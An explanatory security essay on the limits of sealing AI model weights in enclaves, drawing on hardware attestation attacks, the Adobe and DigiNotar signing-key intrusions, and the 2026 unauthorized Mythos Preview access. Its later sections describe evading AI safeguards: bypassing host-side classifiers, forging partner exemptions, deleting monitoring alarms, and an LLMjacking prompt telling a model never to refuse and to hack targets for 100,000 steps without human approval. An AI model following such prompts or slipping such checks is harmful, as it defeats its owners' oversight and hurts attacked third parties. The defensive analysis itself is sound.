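# What an attacker can do with sealed AI model weights from a compromised host

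## What sealing protects and what a compromised host can still command

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned during training. A large model has hundreds of billions of them, sometimes trillions, and they fill terabytes of storage. Together with the architecture, the plan that fixes which numbers are multiplied and in what order, they are all anyone needs to run the model. Weights are expensive to produce. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Because weights are also easy to copy, developers want a way to let people use a model without letting anyone take it. Sealing the weights in hardware is one way to do this.

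The idea comes from cryptography. A hardware security module, or HSM, is a tamper-resistant box that stores a secret key. To sign a new program, a software company sends the box a short digest of the file and gets a signature back. The box has no command that returns the key. A sealed model would similarly take in a prompt and return text, with no command that returns the weights. Running the trained model to produce an output is called inference. The hardware turns the prompt into numbers, passes them through the weights layer by layer, and produces one token (a piece of text, about four characters of English) at a time.

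In 2024, RAND recommended developing such a box for AI. The closest equivalent in data centres today is the enclave, a protected area of hardware whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read. An administrator with full rights who dumps the server's entire memory to disk will find only encrypted bytes where the enclave's memory is. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), recent NVIDIA chips extend this protection from the main processor to the graphics processors that do most of the computation, so it covers prompts, generated tokens and weights.

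Attestation lets an outsider check that an enclave is running the right program. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the code it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The model's owner releases the key that decrypts the weights only if the fingerprint matches that of the code the owner approved.

The host is the ordinary computer around the enclave. It runs the operating system and the network connection, starts the enclave, and carries messages to and from it. The client is the person or program whose requests the sealed hardware accepts as authorised, such as a programmer at a bank or a script the bank runs overnight.

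Enclave designers expect the host to be compromised. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, assumes the attacker has complete control of every machine in the system, including the one running the enclave, and requires only that the inside of the enclave stay private. That requirement does not address what the attacker can get the enclave to do.

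### One request, there and back

Suppose the programmer at the bank pastes in a thousand lines of payment code and asks the model to find security flaws. In the simpler of the two arrangements that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the request travels to the provider under ordinary web encryption, and the provider's host decrypts it before passing it on.

At that point an intruder on the host can read the bank's code. He can change the programmer's request for a list of repairs into a request for a working attack. He can also save the request and resubmit it later, or write his own and send it under the bank's name. The enclave's only link to the outside is a tunnel to the host, so genuine and invented requests arrive by the same route. The enclave will answer both unless it checks something that the host cannot fake.

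While the model runs, the intruder cannot access the weights or any intermediate computations. He can still measure the answer's length and how long it takes to generate. He can also slow the machine down or switch it off, which no enclave prevents. *PAL\*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting large models, puts denial of service out of scope, as such designs commonly do.

Then the answer comes back through the host in readable form. The intruder can copy it, delete the line about the most serious flaw, or make up a reply without querying the model.

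The other arrangement is end-to-end encryption. The client first fetches the enclave's attestation, checks the fingerprint, and encrypts the request with a public key in the attestation, so that only the enclave can decrypt it. The intruder sees encrypted bytes, how many there are, and when they are sent. If he changes them, a properly designed enclave rejects the message. Replaying them may still work unless the hardware records which requests it has already answered, but he can't read the reply.

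The intruder can still make up his own requests, though. Anyone can encrypt a question with the public key, and he can read the answers to questions he asked himself. End-to-end encryption keeps the bank's code private but doesn't establish who is asking, so it may not stop someone who wants the model rather than the bank's code.

Even the privacy that sealing provides is weaker than it appears. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to the connection it arrives on, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). None stopped an attacker from relaying a genuine server's attestation, so a client could check one machine and encrypt its data for another.

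### Possession and use

Sealing aims to limit an intruder to using the owner's copy of the model, which is possible only while the intruder stays connected and undetected. It is meant to keep the intruder from possessing a working copy of the weights, which could be run anywhere, indefinitely and without monitoring.

RAND's report explains why developers most fear an attacker possessing the weights. The weights are the product of all the computing power, training data and improvements in method that went into the model, so a thief who has them needs only the architecture and computing power for inference. The architecture is a much smaller piece of information than the weights, many more employees know it, and it can perhaps be deduced from the weights. RAND estimated that computing power for inference costs under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the $78 million that GPT-4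 reportedly cost to train would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

The owner of a stolen model also cannot monitor the thief's use of it or cut off access by closing an account, and the thief avoids any refusals built into the service around the model. The owner cannot undo the theft either. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

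An intruder who can only use the model has less power on each of these points. The owner can record requests, slow them down, and cut the intruder off once the intrusion is discovered. The hardware also limits how many tokens the intruder can generate.

But using a model and possessing it overlap. An intruder keeps whatever the model has already given him, and working attack code is just as useful after he loses access. With enough answers, he can also train a substitute model, which is a kind of partial possession. RAND lists this among its 38 ways of stealing weights, but it explicitly excludes the misuse of legitimate interfaces. Its five security levels therefore grade how hard a model is to steal, and a system could score well on them while an intruder queries the model all day through its normal interface.

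### Three footholds

How much use an intruder gets depends on where he stands.

An attacker who compromises the host gets the traffic of every client that connects through it. Where encryption ends at the host, the attacker can probably also impersonate any of those clients, because the enclave relies on the host to identify who sent each request.

A compromised client gives an attacker less access but is harder to spot. The intruder has an authorised user's laptop or password, so his requests pass every test the hardware can apply. End-to-end encryption works for him as it did for the user. He cannot see other clients' traffic, and any limits on that user's requests also apply to him. Sealed keys have the same weakness. In 2012, intruders at Adobe got their malware signed without needing to extract the signing key.

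Compromised code inside the seal is the worst of the three, because that code has to read the weights to compute with them. Even without an export command, it can write them out a little at a time, disguised as answers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe several ways in. An attacker can tamper with the computers that build the enclave's software, exploit a bug in how the enclave reads its input, or start an old version that has a known flaw and can still access the decryption key. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one widely used enclave technology, states that "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." Attestation is therefore little help against any of these attacks if the owner has unknowingly approved the bad code.

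From the host or from a client, by contrast, the intruder has to work with the commands that the sealed hardware accepts. RAND's description of a typical public interface includes inference, token likelihoods and fine-tuning by customers, so none of the following is exotic:

- He can run the model, setting it a task such as finding flaws in somebody else's software and keeping the result.
- He can harvest outputs, asking questions by the thousand and training another model on the answers, which is called distillation.
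- He can read the logits, the raw scores the model gives every possible next token, which carry more information about the weights than the chosen words do.
- He can fine-tune the model, submitting training examples that change its weights or add a small set of new ones, and so change what it is willing to do.

### The assumption that the seal holds

An intruder is limited to those four commands only if the seal holds. This means nothing outside can read the protected memory, nobody can forge an attestation, the code inside is the code the owner meant to approve, and the intruder cannot get the key to the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example of the last condition failing, in which a developer stores its encrypted weights and their key with the same cloud company. An intruder who takes over the administrator's account can edit one access policy to give himself the right to decrypt,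 then steal the model without touching the enclave.

Physical attacks have already broken the commercial enclaves. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026), disclosed in October 2025, extracted Intel attestation keys by eavesdropping on a server's memory with under $1,000 of equipment. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) forged attestations on Intel machines with a $159 circuit board that drops writes to memory. Intel and AMD treat such attacks as out of scope, so these enclaves can be relied on only where the owner can trust everyone who gets near the server, including technicians and whoever delivered the parts.

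Attacks that don't need physical access are more relevant to a compromised host. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) shows that an attacker who controls only the hypervisor (the host software that runs virtual machines) and the motherboard's firmware can break AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects whole virtual machines. When an AMD server starts, a security co-processor fills in a table of who may access each page of memory. The malicious firmware diverts those writes, leaving the table partly blank. The hypervisor can then read and change memory that the table should have protected, and can also forge attestations.

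A related attack called Mior became public in November 2026. It sends the co-processor's writes to a graphics card that the attacker controls. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that all 1,000 attempts succeeded on the one chip the researchers tested. AMD's firmware fix dates from August, but the company planned to give server makers the platform update only in December. For a sealed model, the forged attestation is probably the more serious part of these attacks, because an owner who releases the decryption key to any machine with a valid attestation would also release it to the attacker's machine.

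These results make the assumption that the seal holds a generous one for hardware on sale in 2026, but it is still useful. FABRICKED and Mior both require control of the firmware, which an intruder who has only taken over the host's operating system doesn't yet have. Manufacturers can also patch flaws of this kind, whereas they cannot easily patch the memory encryption that TEE.fail exploits. The assumption also establishes the minimum harm a compromised host can do to the model's owner, which is whatever the intruder can gain by running, harvesting, reading logits and fine-tuning while the seal holds. If the seal breaks, he has possession of the weights, with all the consequences RAND describes.

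## How intruders used sealed signing keys at Adobe and DigiNotar

Companies have kept signing keys in hardware security modules for decades, so past intrusions show what attackers do when they reach a computer that can send requests to one of these modules. In 2011 an intruder used the sealed keys of DigiNotar, a Dutch company, to sign hundreds of false web certificates. In 2012 intruders used Adobe's sealed key to sign their malware. Neither investigation found that a key had left its device.

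### What a signature proves

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The owner signs with a private key, which stays secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, explains that a valid signature on a program proves that a particular party had control of the file when it was signed and that nobody has changed it since. The signature doesn't prove that the program is harmless, or that anyone at the company looked at it.

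The person checking a signature also has to know whose public key it is. They can find this in a certificate, a small file that ties a public key to a name and carries the signature of a certificate authority, a company that verifies identities. Operating systems and browsers come with a list of authorities they accept.

Web certificates do the same job for websites. When a browser connects to google.com, the server presents a certificate and shows that it holds the matching private key. In 2011 most browsers would accept a certificate for google.com from any authority they trusted, even one Google had never dealt with. Someone with a false certificate and a way to redirect traffic could therefore pose as Google without setting off a warning.

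Adobe's key signed programs, and DigiNotar's keys signed certificates. In both cases a signature was valuable because millions of computers would accept it automatically.

### Adobe, 2012

*Adobe certification revocation for October 4th* (Esler, 2012) quotes Adobe's account of the intrusion at length. Adobe believed that the intruders first got into another of its machines and moved from there to a build server, which turns source code into finished programs. The build server's configuration did not meet Adobe's standards for such machines, and Adobe had failed to notice this when it gave the server access to the signing service.

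The build server had few privileges. It could read the source code of one product, which was not Flash Player or Adobe Reader, and Adobe found no sign that the intruders had changed that code. The server's only access to the signing keys was the right to send files to the signing service. The intruders used it to submit their own files by the same protocol that Adobe used for its real software, and the service signed them.

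Adobe's *Security Advisory* (2012) reports that the service signed the first malicious file on the evening of 25 July 2012, Pacific time, and two more the next evening, 27 seconds apart. Two of the files were PwDump7, a tool that extracts password hashes (scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to crack) from Windows, and an encryption library it uses. The third was a separate tool, myGeeksmail.dll, an add-on for Microsoft's web server software that, according to Silicon UK, could intercept and alter web traffic.

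The encryption library was an ordinary, clean file. *Adobe Cert Used to Sign Malware* (Sean, 2012), a post from the security company F-Secure, reports hundreds of thousands of sightings of it on customers' machines. The intruders probably signed it so that every part of the tool would carry Adobe's signature. A reader commenting on Esler's post suggested that this would help on servers that run only programs from approved publishers. Silicon UK adds that many security products did not scan files signed by large vendors.

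Adobe learned of the three extra signatures when someone sent it the signed files. *Adobe servers hacked* (Paul, 2012) cites a Wired report that the files arrived on the evening of 12 September, seven weeks after the first signature. Nothing in Adobe's account suggests that its own monitoring had detected the signatures. *Adobe finds a code-signing server has been hacked* (The Next Web, 2012) reports that the company shut down its signing system within minutes of receiving PwDump7.

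SecurityWeek's *Adobe Revoking Code Signing Certificate Used To Sign Malware* reports a spokeswoman's statement that Adobe kept its keys in hardware security modules at physically secure sites, and that its investigation had confirmed that the key was not extracted. This is Adobe's own finding, and no outside investigator published a full report. But the finding fits the rest of the evidence, because intruders with a copy of the key would not have needed to go through the build server.

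iTnews' *Adobe revokes all code signed since 10 July* (2012) reported that F-Secure saw none of the signed files among its customers and that Microsoft's data showed only highly targeted attacks. Such narrow use is little evidence of how much the targets were harmed. Tools like these need to work in only a few places, because attackers use them to gain more privileges and move between machines once they are inside a network, as Adobe's security chief, Brad Arkin, explained in a post quoted by CRN's *Adobe Signing Certificates Commandeered For Malicious Utilities*.

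Adobe built a temporary signing system from scratch. People working offline checked that each file was Adobe software before the system signed it. On 4 October the company revoked the old certificate for all code signed after 00:00 GMT on 10 July. That cut-off was just over two weeks before the first known malicious signature, presumably to cover any earlier ones that Adobe had not found.

### DigiNotar, 2011

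DigiNotar was a certificate authority that browsers accepted worldwide. It also issued certificates for Dutch government services and for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones. At the end of August 2011 it hired the security company Fox-IT to investigate a break-in. Fox-IT's final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), draws on disk images of 265 systems and is far more detailed than anything published about Adobe.

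DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a netHSM, a hardware security module that several computers can share. Eight servers ran the software that issued certificates and connected to the netHSM over an internal network. The main servers and the netHSM stood in a room behind a hand scanner, a PIN pad and a double set of doors. Before a key could sign anything, an authorised employee had to activate it by putting a smartcard into the netHSM and entering a PIN.

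Each customer's application also went through vetting, and two people had to approve it. An employee then passed it to one of the certificate servers, where software automatically had the netHSM sign it.

On 17 June 2011 the intruder broke into two of DigiNotar's public web servers, which were running an outdated version of DotNetNuke, a program for managing websites. A settings file on one of them contained the unencrypted password to a database in the office network. He probably used it to get into the database server, where he could run his own programs. He also collected password hashes, including one for an administrator whose password was easy to crack.

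By 1 July the intruder had reached the protected part of the network, and shortly before midnight he was using an administrator account valid on every certificate server. He had written small programs that disguised remote desktop sessions as encrypted web traffic. Through these sessions he could see the screen and control the mouse on machines kept behind a hand scanner and double doors.

It then took him nine days to get a certificate. His first attempts, on 2 July, failed, and that night one component of the software crashed, probably because of his experiments. Between 7 and 9 July somebody, apparently the intruder, reissued old requests outside office hours. At 13:05 on 10 July he succeeded, with a certificate covering every address that ends in google.com. By midnight he had 85 certificates from that server. On a second server he produced another 198 in four hours, about one every 73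 seconds. Fox-IT recovered a script from that server containing two lists of 113 requests each, along with a personal message. Another 124 certificates followed on 18 July and 124 more on 20 July, bringing the known total to 531.

The netHSM could sign the false certificates only because the keys were active. Fox-IT inferred this from DigiNotar's revocation lists, which name the certificates that software should no longer accept. Certificate authorities publish these lists regularly and sign them with the same key that signs certificates. One company can run many authorities, each with its own key. According to the logs, DigiNotar's servers automatically produced lists for 62 authorities, some of them only for testing. The 62 included all four authorities that had issued false certificates on the second server. Their keys must have been active, apparently all the time, so that the lists could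 go out without anyone fetching a smartcard.

The intruder also took over a server that handled certificates for electronic payments in shops on behalf of a company called CCV, and installed a password-cracking program there. But DigiNotar said the smartcard for that key had stayed in a vault throughout, and the server's logs showed no activity. CCV's was the only certificate authority that Fox-IT could clear. If DigiNotar was right about the card, the inactive key stayed safe even though the intruder fully controlled the server.

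Most of the known damage came from one of the 531 certificates, issued for google.com. From 4 August, many people in Iran who tried to reach Google were connected instead to an impostor's server that presented this certificate. The impostor could read their email and collect their passwords. DigiNotar's records show the scale because many browsers check with the issuing authority that a certificate is still valid. By 29 August, DigiNotar's server had answered "good" 654,313 times, to 298,140 different internet addresses. About 95% of the requests came from Iran. The number of victims is less certain, since people can share an address or use more than one.

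DigiNotar had by then known about the break-in for weeks. On 19 July, staff repaired a broken automatic test, which immediately flagged certificates that had no matching record in the office files. Over the next eight days, the company revoked the ones it could find and believed the incident was over, but it had missed the one in use. A Gmail user in Iran exposed that certificate on 28 August when he posted a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites.

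### What Fox-IT could not establish

The number 531 is a minimum. Fox-IT got it by searching the logs for names that DigiNotar would never have approved, such as the CIA's website or "VeriSign Root CA". A false certificate with an ordinary name would not have stood out.

The logs were poor evidence because the certificate software wrote them to servers on which the intruder had full administrative rights. Fox-IT found deleted database records, a gap of about six and a half hours after the first night's work on the second server, and an eight-hour gap on the server that issued government certificates. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that suspicious entries might indicate unauthorized activity, but that their absence could not rule it out. The netHSM kept its own records only briefly and lost them whenever someone switched it off. The manufacturer recommended copying them to a separate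 machine, but DigiNotar had not done so, and the records were gone when Fox-IT arrived.

Fox-IT could not find the certificates for 198 of the 531 log entries. It also found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate, two of them on the government server. Some of these could have come from software faults or abandoned requests, but one belonged to the Google certificate used in Iran. The investigators found that serial number only in a deleted file they had recovered.

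The software could probably also produce a certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one, with only the public key different. DigiNotar therefore couldn't vouch even for certificates that seemed to predate the break-in.

Fox-IT also did not learn exactly how staff activated the keys in the netHSM, whether one smartcard could activate several, or whether the system could restart without anyone present. It did not rule out that the intruder had bypassed the certificate software and sent requests straight to the netHSM. The files the government server used to communicate with the device had unusual dates from the night of 2 July, although their contents matched the manufacturer's originals. The explanation that keys were left active is therefore well supported for the authorities with automatic revocation lists, but less certain for the rest.

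### Two ways of leaving a key usable

Adobe's signing service accepted requests only from approved machines, and the build server was one of them. Nothing between that server and the key checked whether a file was Adobe's, so an intruder who took over that one badly configured server could get any file signed.

DigiNotar had the kind of controls that Adobe lacked, but in the wrong places. Two people approved requests in an office application, which recorded their approval in a database, but the netHSM could not read that record. An intruder could therefore bypass the approvers by sending requests from a certificate server. The smartcard was a better control because the netHSM enforced it, but only at activation. After that, the server could request any number of signatures.

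Both arrangements had practical reasons behind them. Software companies sign builds automatically, often many times a day, and certificate authorities must publish revocation lists on schedule, including at weekends. It is inconvenient to have someone present with a smartcard each time. The owner of a sealed AI model has a harder version of this problem because it may have to authorise millions of requests a day.

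### Remedies

Signing systems already had some of the following measures before 2011. Both break-ins show what each can do, and where it has to sit.

Cooper and colleagues divide code signing among a developer, who submits code, a signer, who controls the keys, and a verifier, which is usually software on the customer's computer. The signer checks who is making a request and whether they are authorized to make it. That check alone would not have stopped the Adobe intruders, because their request came from a real build server that was authorized to make it. The guidance also mentions a further step, in which the signer checks whether the code itself is trustworthy. Adobe needed this step, and its temporary service included it.

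*What Are Code Signing Best Practices?*, from the large certificate authority DigiCert, recommends having different people administer keys and sign with them. This addresses DigiNotar's failure more directly, because an account meant for administering Windows was enough to operate the certificate software on several servers there.

A quorum rule requires several people, such as any three of five cardholders, to agree before a key can be used. Cooper and colleagues say that a signing system may require two or more trusted people to approve a request. At Adobe, a second person who examined the file would probably have noticed that a password-stealing tool was not an Adobe product.

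The digest that reaches a hardware security module looks like a random number to a person. If the approvers rely on the compromised host to tell them which file the digest belongs to, an intruder can show them a genuine program and submit the digest of a malicious one. To prevent this, the approvers have to compute the digest themselves on a machine the intruder doesn't control, and the device that holds the key has to check their approval. DigiNotar's two-person rule met neither condition.

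The most direct fix for DigiNotar's problem would have been a key that locks again after every signature. PKCS #11, a widely used programming interface for these devices, has a setting that requires the PIN each time a program uses a key. With that setting on, the netHSM would have refused the intruder's requests until an employee unlocked the key.

Even so, the intruder could have waited until staff activated a key for legitimate work. Fox-IT points out that a compromised server could slip in a false request at that moment. Requiring staff to activate the key for each signature would limit him to one false signature per activation, and the employee might notice that the genuine request had failed. But this requirement is hard to combine with automatic jobs. One solution is to give routine jobs, such as signing revocation lists, a separate key that cannot issue certificates, and to keep the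 issuing key locked.

The device can count how often it has used each key, in memory that the host cannot change. An auditor can then compare the count with the company's own records. Adobe would have found three more signatures than its records accounted for. DigiNotar could have subtracted its genuine certificates and revocation lists from the count to learn how many false certificates existed, a number Fox-IT called unverifiable, though not the names on them.

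A counter can also enforce a daily limit on signatures. This would have worked poorly in both cases, because a few signatures were enough to do serious harm. Adobe's intruders needed only three over two evenings, which any practical limit would allow. A limit might have stopped DigiNotar's intruder during the first night, but his first success was a certificate for google.com, and one such certificate was enough to impersonate Google to about 300,000 IP addresses.

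Fox-IT recommended sending logs to a separate server behind a gateway that only lets data in. An intruder on the certificate servers could still have added misleading entries, but he could not have deleted the true ones already sent. These logs would have helped DigiNotar find the Google certificate in July, when it was revoking the others, and so perhaps avoid the August attack, though they would not have prevented any false certificates from being issued. Adobe took seven weeks to learn of the malware, and regularly comparing its signing logs with its build records could have shortened that time.

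Current industry rules cover only part of this. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026) bind the authorities that issue publicly accepted code-signing certificates. Since June 2023, these rules have required software publishers to keep their keys in hardware, which is a good defence against theft, but Adobe and DigiNotar already did this. Another rule is more relevant to Adobe's failure: companies that offer signing as a service must undergo audits, for audit periods starting after June 2024. Since March 2026, new certificates may last no more than 460 days, compared with two years for the one Adobe revoked, which reduces how long anyone can keep signing under one certificate.

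### Why revocation worked, and what it cost

Both companies could withdraw signatures after the fact because a signature works only when somebody else's software checks and accepts it, and that software can be updated to reject it. Most of an AI model's output can't be withdrawn this way. Attack code written by a model, for example, runs whether or not the model's owner approves.

Adobe's task was fairly simple. It could set the July cut-off because it knew which certificate the intruders had used, and because signed files can carry a timestamp from an independent service that records when they were signed. The certificate dated from December 2010, so the signatures on about 19 months of older Adobe software stayed valid.

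Adobe had to use a new certificate to re-sign any software it had signed later, then send it out as an update. It delayed the revocation until 4 October to give customers time to prepare, so the malicious signatures stayed valid for three weeks after Adobe discovered them. Even that was too fast for some administrators. Ray P (2012), in *Adobe certificate server hacked*, complained that companies that did not let Adobe's programs update themselves had a week from the public announcement to replace everything.

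Revocation was also a weak defence against the malicious tools. Adobe tested moving its certificate to Windows' list of untrusted certificates, and the malicious files still ran. It advised administrators to block those files by their digests instead, which works only for files that someone has already found.

DigiNotar had a harder time because it didn't know which certificates to revoke. Revoking a certificate requires its serial number, which the logs had not recorded. When the Google certificate became public, staff could not find it in their own software, so they created another certificate with the same serial number and revoked that. The problem was worse because browsers checked for revoked certificates with a server that, following the standard of the time, treated any serial number it didn't recognise as valid.

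On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar reversed the rule so that the server rejected every serial number that did not appear in the company's records of genuine certificates. The server could then reject false certificates that nobody had found yet. But some software, such as Internet Explorer 6, never checked with the server, and a false certificate with a serial number copied from a genuine one would still have passed.

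The only remaining option was to revoke the certificate authorities themselves. On 3 September the Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers that had not already done so followed. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. Its customers included lawyers, notaries and ministries, and its certificates supported services such as vehicle and property registration, so they could not all be cancelled at once. The government certificates and those for legal signatures lasted until 28 September, and most of the others until 1 November. The Dutch tax administration kept using its own DigiNotar certificates after that, with extra security measures.

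## Running a restricted model: the Claude Mythos Preview access of April 2026

The intruders at Adobe and DigiNotar wanted signatures, whereas an intruder with access to a sealed AI model wants the model's answers. An incident from April 2026 shows one way to get them. On 7 April, the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it had decided not to sell to the public. Two weeks later, a news report claimed that members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

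Anthropic restricted the model because it was good at attacking software. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), in testing it found thousands of zero-days (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look for flaws overnight and had working exploits by morning. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company offered the model to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable.

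### How the group got in

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the unauthorized access on 21 April, citing documents and one person who asked not to be named. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

Slashdot's post of the same title quotes Bloomberg's report at length. The group belonged to a Discord channel whose members hunt for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that search sites such as GitHub for details developers have left exposed. One member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and so had permission to use some of them. A data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, had revealed the format of the web addresses Anthropic gives its models. The group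 used that format to guess the new model's address and got in with the contractor's access.

If this account is right, the contractor's permission apparently worked on any model whose address the group could find, including one the contractor had no approval to use. The group would not have needed to break encryption or forge credentials.

The source said the group had used Mythos Preview regularly since launch day but had avoided cybersecurity tasks. Its members built simple websites instead, hoping to avoid Anthropic's notice. The source also claimed they had access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

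Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its vendors' systems. It told reporters it had no evidence that its own systems were affected or that the activity extended beyond that vendor. A week later, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a state security bulletin, relayed a further statement from Anthropic that it had revoked the access and had no other concerns about access control. Citing public reporting, the bulletin put the number of people involved at three.

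It is fairly certain that outsiders used the model through a vendor and that this had ended by 28 April. The claims about the guessed address, the harmless websites and the other models rest on the word of one person, who had an obvious interest in making the group look harmless. The live demonstration supports the claim that the group had access, but it doesn't show what they had done with it before. Only the logs kept by Anthropic or the vendor could settle that. Anthropic's first statement suggests that the company learned of the access from journalists, much as Adobe learned of malware signed with its certificate from someone who sent in the files.

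*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, who argued that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, June 2026) lists concern about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported reasons for the shutdown. Lindner was guessing, and a government's concern is weak evidence that anyone from China had used the model.

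### A failure on the client's side

The failure was on the client's side, with someone whose requests the system was set up to accept, so even a perfect seal would not have prevented it. None of these reports describes a theft of weights or a breach of sealed hardware.

If Mythos Preview had been running in an enclave with end-to-end encryption, the enclave, while working as intended, would still have answered the unauthorized group's prompts and kept them private from the host.

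Stronger logins might not have helped either. Intruders had taken over Adobe's build server, but the contractor here seems to have been a willing member of the group, who could have supplied a fingerprint or security token as easily as a password. No check confirmed that the contractor was approved to use this model.

Sealing the weights can leave almost no one able to copy them, but it doesn't reduce the number of people authorised to run the model. Lindner estimated that thousands of employees across the partner companies probably had access to Mythos Preview, which he thought made a leak nearly inevitable. Even with sealed weights, any of those employees could let a friend run the model.

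### What the answers are worth

An intruder's most obvious gain is answers from a model that he cannot buy access to. Their value depends on how much better the restricted model is than the best one on sale. In April 2026 the difference was large. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes a striking leap over Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best.

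The gap closed a few months later, when Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*, it is the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, which is at least comparable to Mythos Preview and costs much less to use. From then on, a person who wanted ordinary programming help had little reason to break in. Stolen weights lose value in the same way as stolen access, so an intruder who gets in early gains much more than one who arrives six months later.

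The attacker also gets free computing, and criminals already steal AI access for that reason alone. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, after "large language model". *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes one such operation, which researchers at the security company Symantec caught in the summer of 2026 using a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The operators mistook the decoy for a real model and sent it their entire working prompt, with definitions of about 74 tools that the model could use. The prompt instructed the model to scan for new targets, break into common kinds of web software, steal databases and credentials, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. The model was to continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval.

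The decoy carried out none of this, so Symantec's evidence shows what the operators wanted but not how much they have stolen. The decoy also logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or bots looking for reachable models, trying stolen API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach paid services) or searching for exposed configuration files. These requests show a lot of interest in free inference, but they can't be used to estimate how much money was lost.

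The operators' choice of targets is better evidence of what they want. They look for self-run model servers that the owners have left open, gateways connected to a company's paid accounts, and hastily built test systems. Many self-run servers hold models whose weights anyone can download for free. An operator who hijacks one of those servers gains nothing from its weights, so sealing them would protect only what he could already download. He wants somebody else to pay for the processors and the abuse to appear under somebody else's name, so that a provider bans the victim instead of him.

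### Where the filters run

An intruder may also get a model without its usual restrictions. Whether he does depends largely on where those restrictions are.

Some of the safeguards are in the weights. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and every copy of the model keeps that training, including a sealed one. Carefully written prompts can sometimes get around it. The LLMjacking operators tried this by telling the model that reading configuration files and API keys was ordinary development work that it should never refuse, and by banning words such as "illegal" and "I can't" from its replies.

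Other restrictions are separate programs. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its generally released models have classifiers that check each request and answer in real time and block prohibited activity such as writing malware. A developer can easily separate these programs from the model. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, as configurations of a single model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that pass questions on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards turned off, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it.

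If a company sells Fable 5 from sealed hardware but runs the classifiers on the host, an intruder who controls the host can bypass them by sending prompts straight to the enclave. In effect, he gets Mythos 5 from a machine meant to serve Fable 5, without reading or changing the weights. An intruder who has only a customer's password can't do this, because his requests still go through the classifiers.

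If the classifiers run inside the enclave as part of the attested code, the intruder on the host can't skip or edit them. End-to-end encryption also requires this placement, because a classifier on the host would receive only encrypted bytes.

An enclave that serves both ordinary customers and trusted partners must determine which kind of client sent each request. If it relies on the host for this information, an intruder on the host can label his own requests as coming from an exempt partner. The enclave needs proof that the host cannot fake, such as an exemption signed by the model's owner.

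The other problem is with filters that only raise an alarm. According to *Project Glasswing*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic used probe classifiers to monitor its partners but did not let the probes block anything. A probe reads the model's internal computations instead of its text, so in a sealed system it would have to run inside the enclave. Its alarms would still have to go out through the host, where an intruder could delete them. A filter that blocks the answer itself does not need the host to deliver a message.

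These safeguards don't help much when the client is exempt from them. Anthropic explains that cyber evaluators and some early partners work with reduced safeguards, because evaluators can't measure what a model can do if a filter keeps stopping it. An evaluator's login may therefore be the best one for an intruder to steal. No report establishes whether the contractor in the April incident had such an exemption. If the account of the websites is true, though, fear of being watched held the group back, rather than a filter.

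### One run can be enough

Limiting how much each client can use the model reduces the harm from some kinds of misuse. A criminal who wants free processing gains less, roughly in proportion to the limit, and so does someone who needs a great many answers to train a copy of the model. Limits don't work as well when a single answer is worth far more than the computing that produced it.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) gives a rough idea of how far apart the two can be. It describes an attack that Mythos Preview found on HAWK, a method for making digital signatures that even a quantum computer should be unable to forge. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, although HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had been through two years of expert review.

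Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of an attack. Halving the strength from 256 bits to 128 cuts the work from 2^256 steps to 2^128, which is still far more than anyone can perform.

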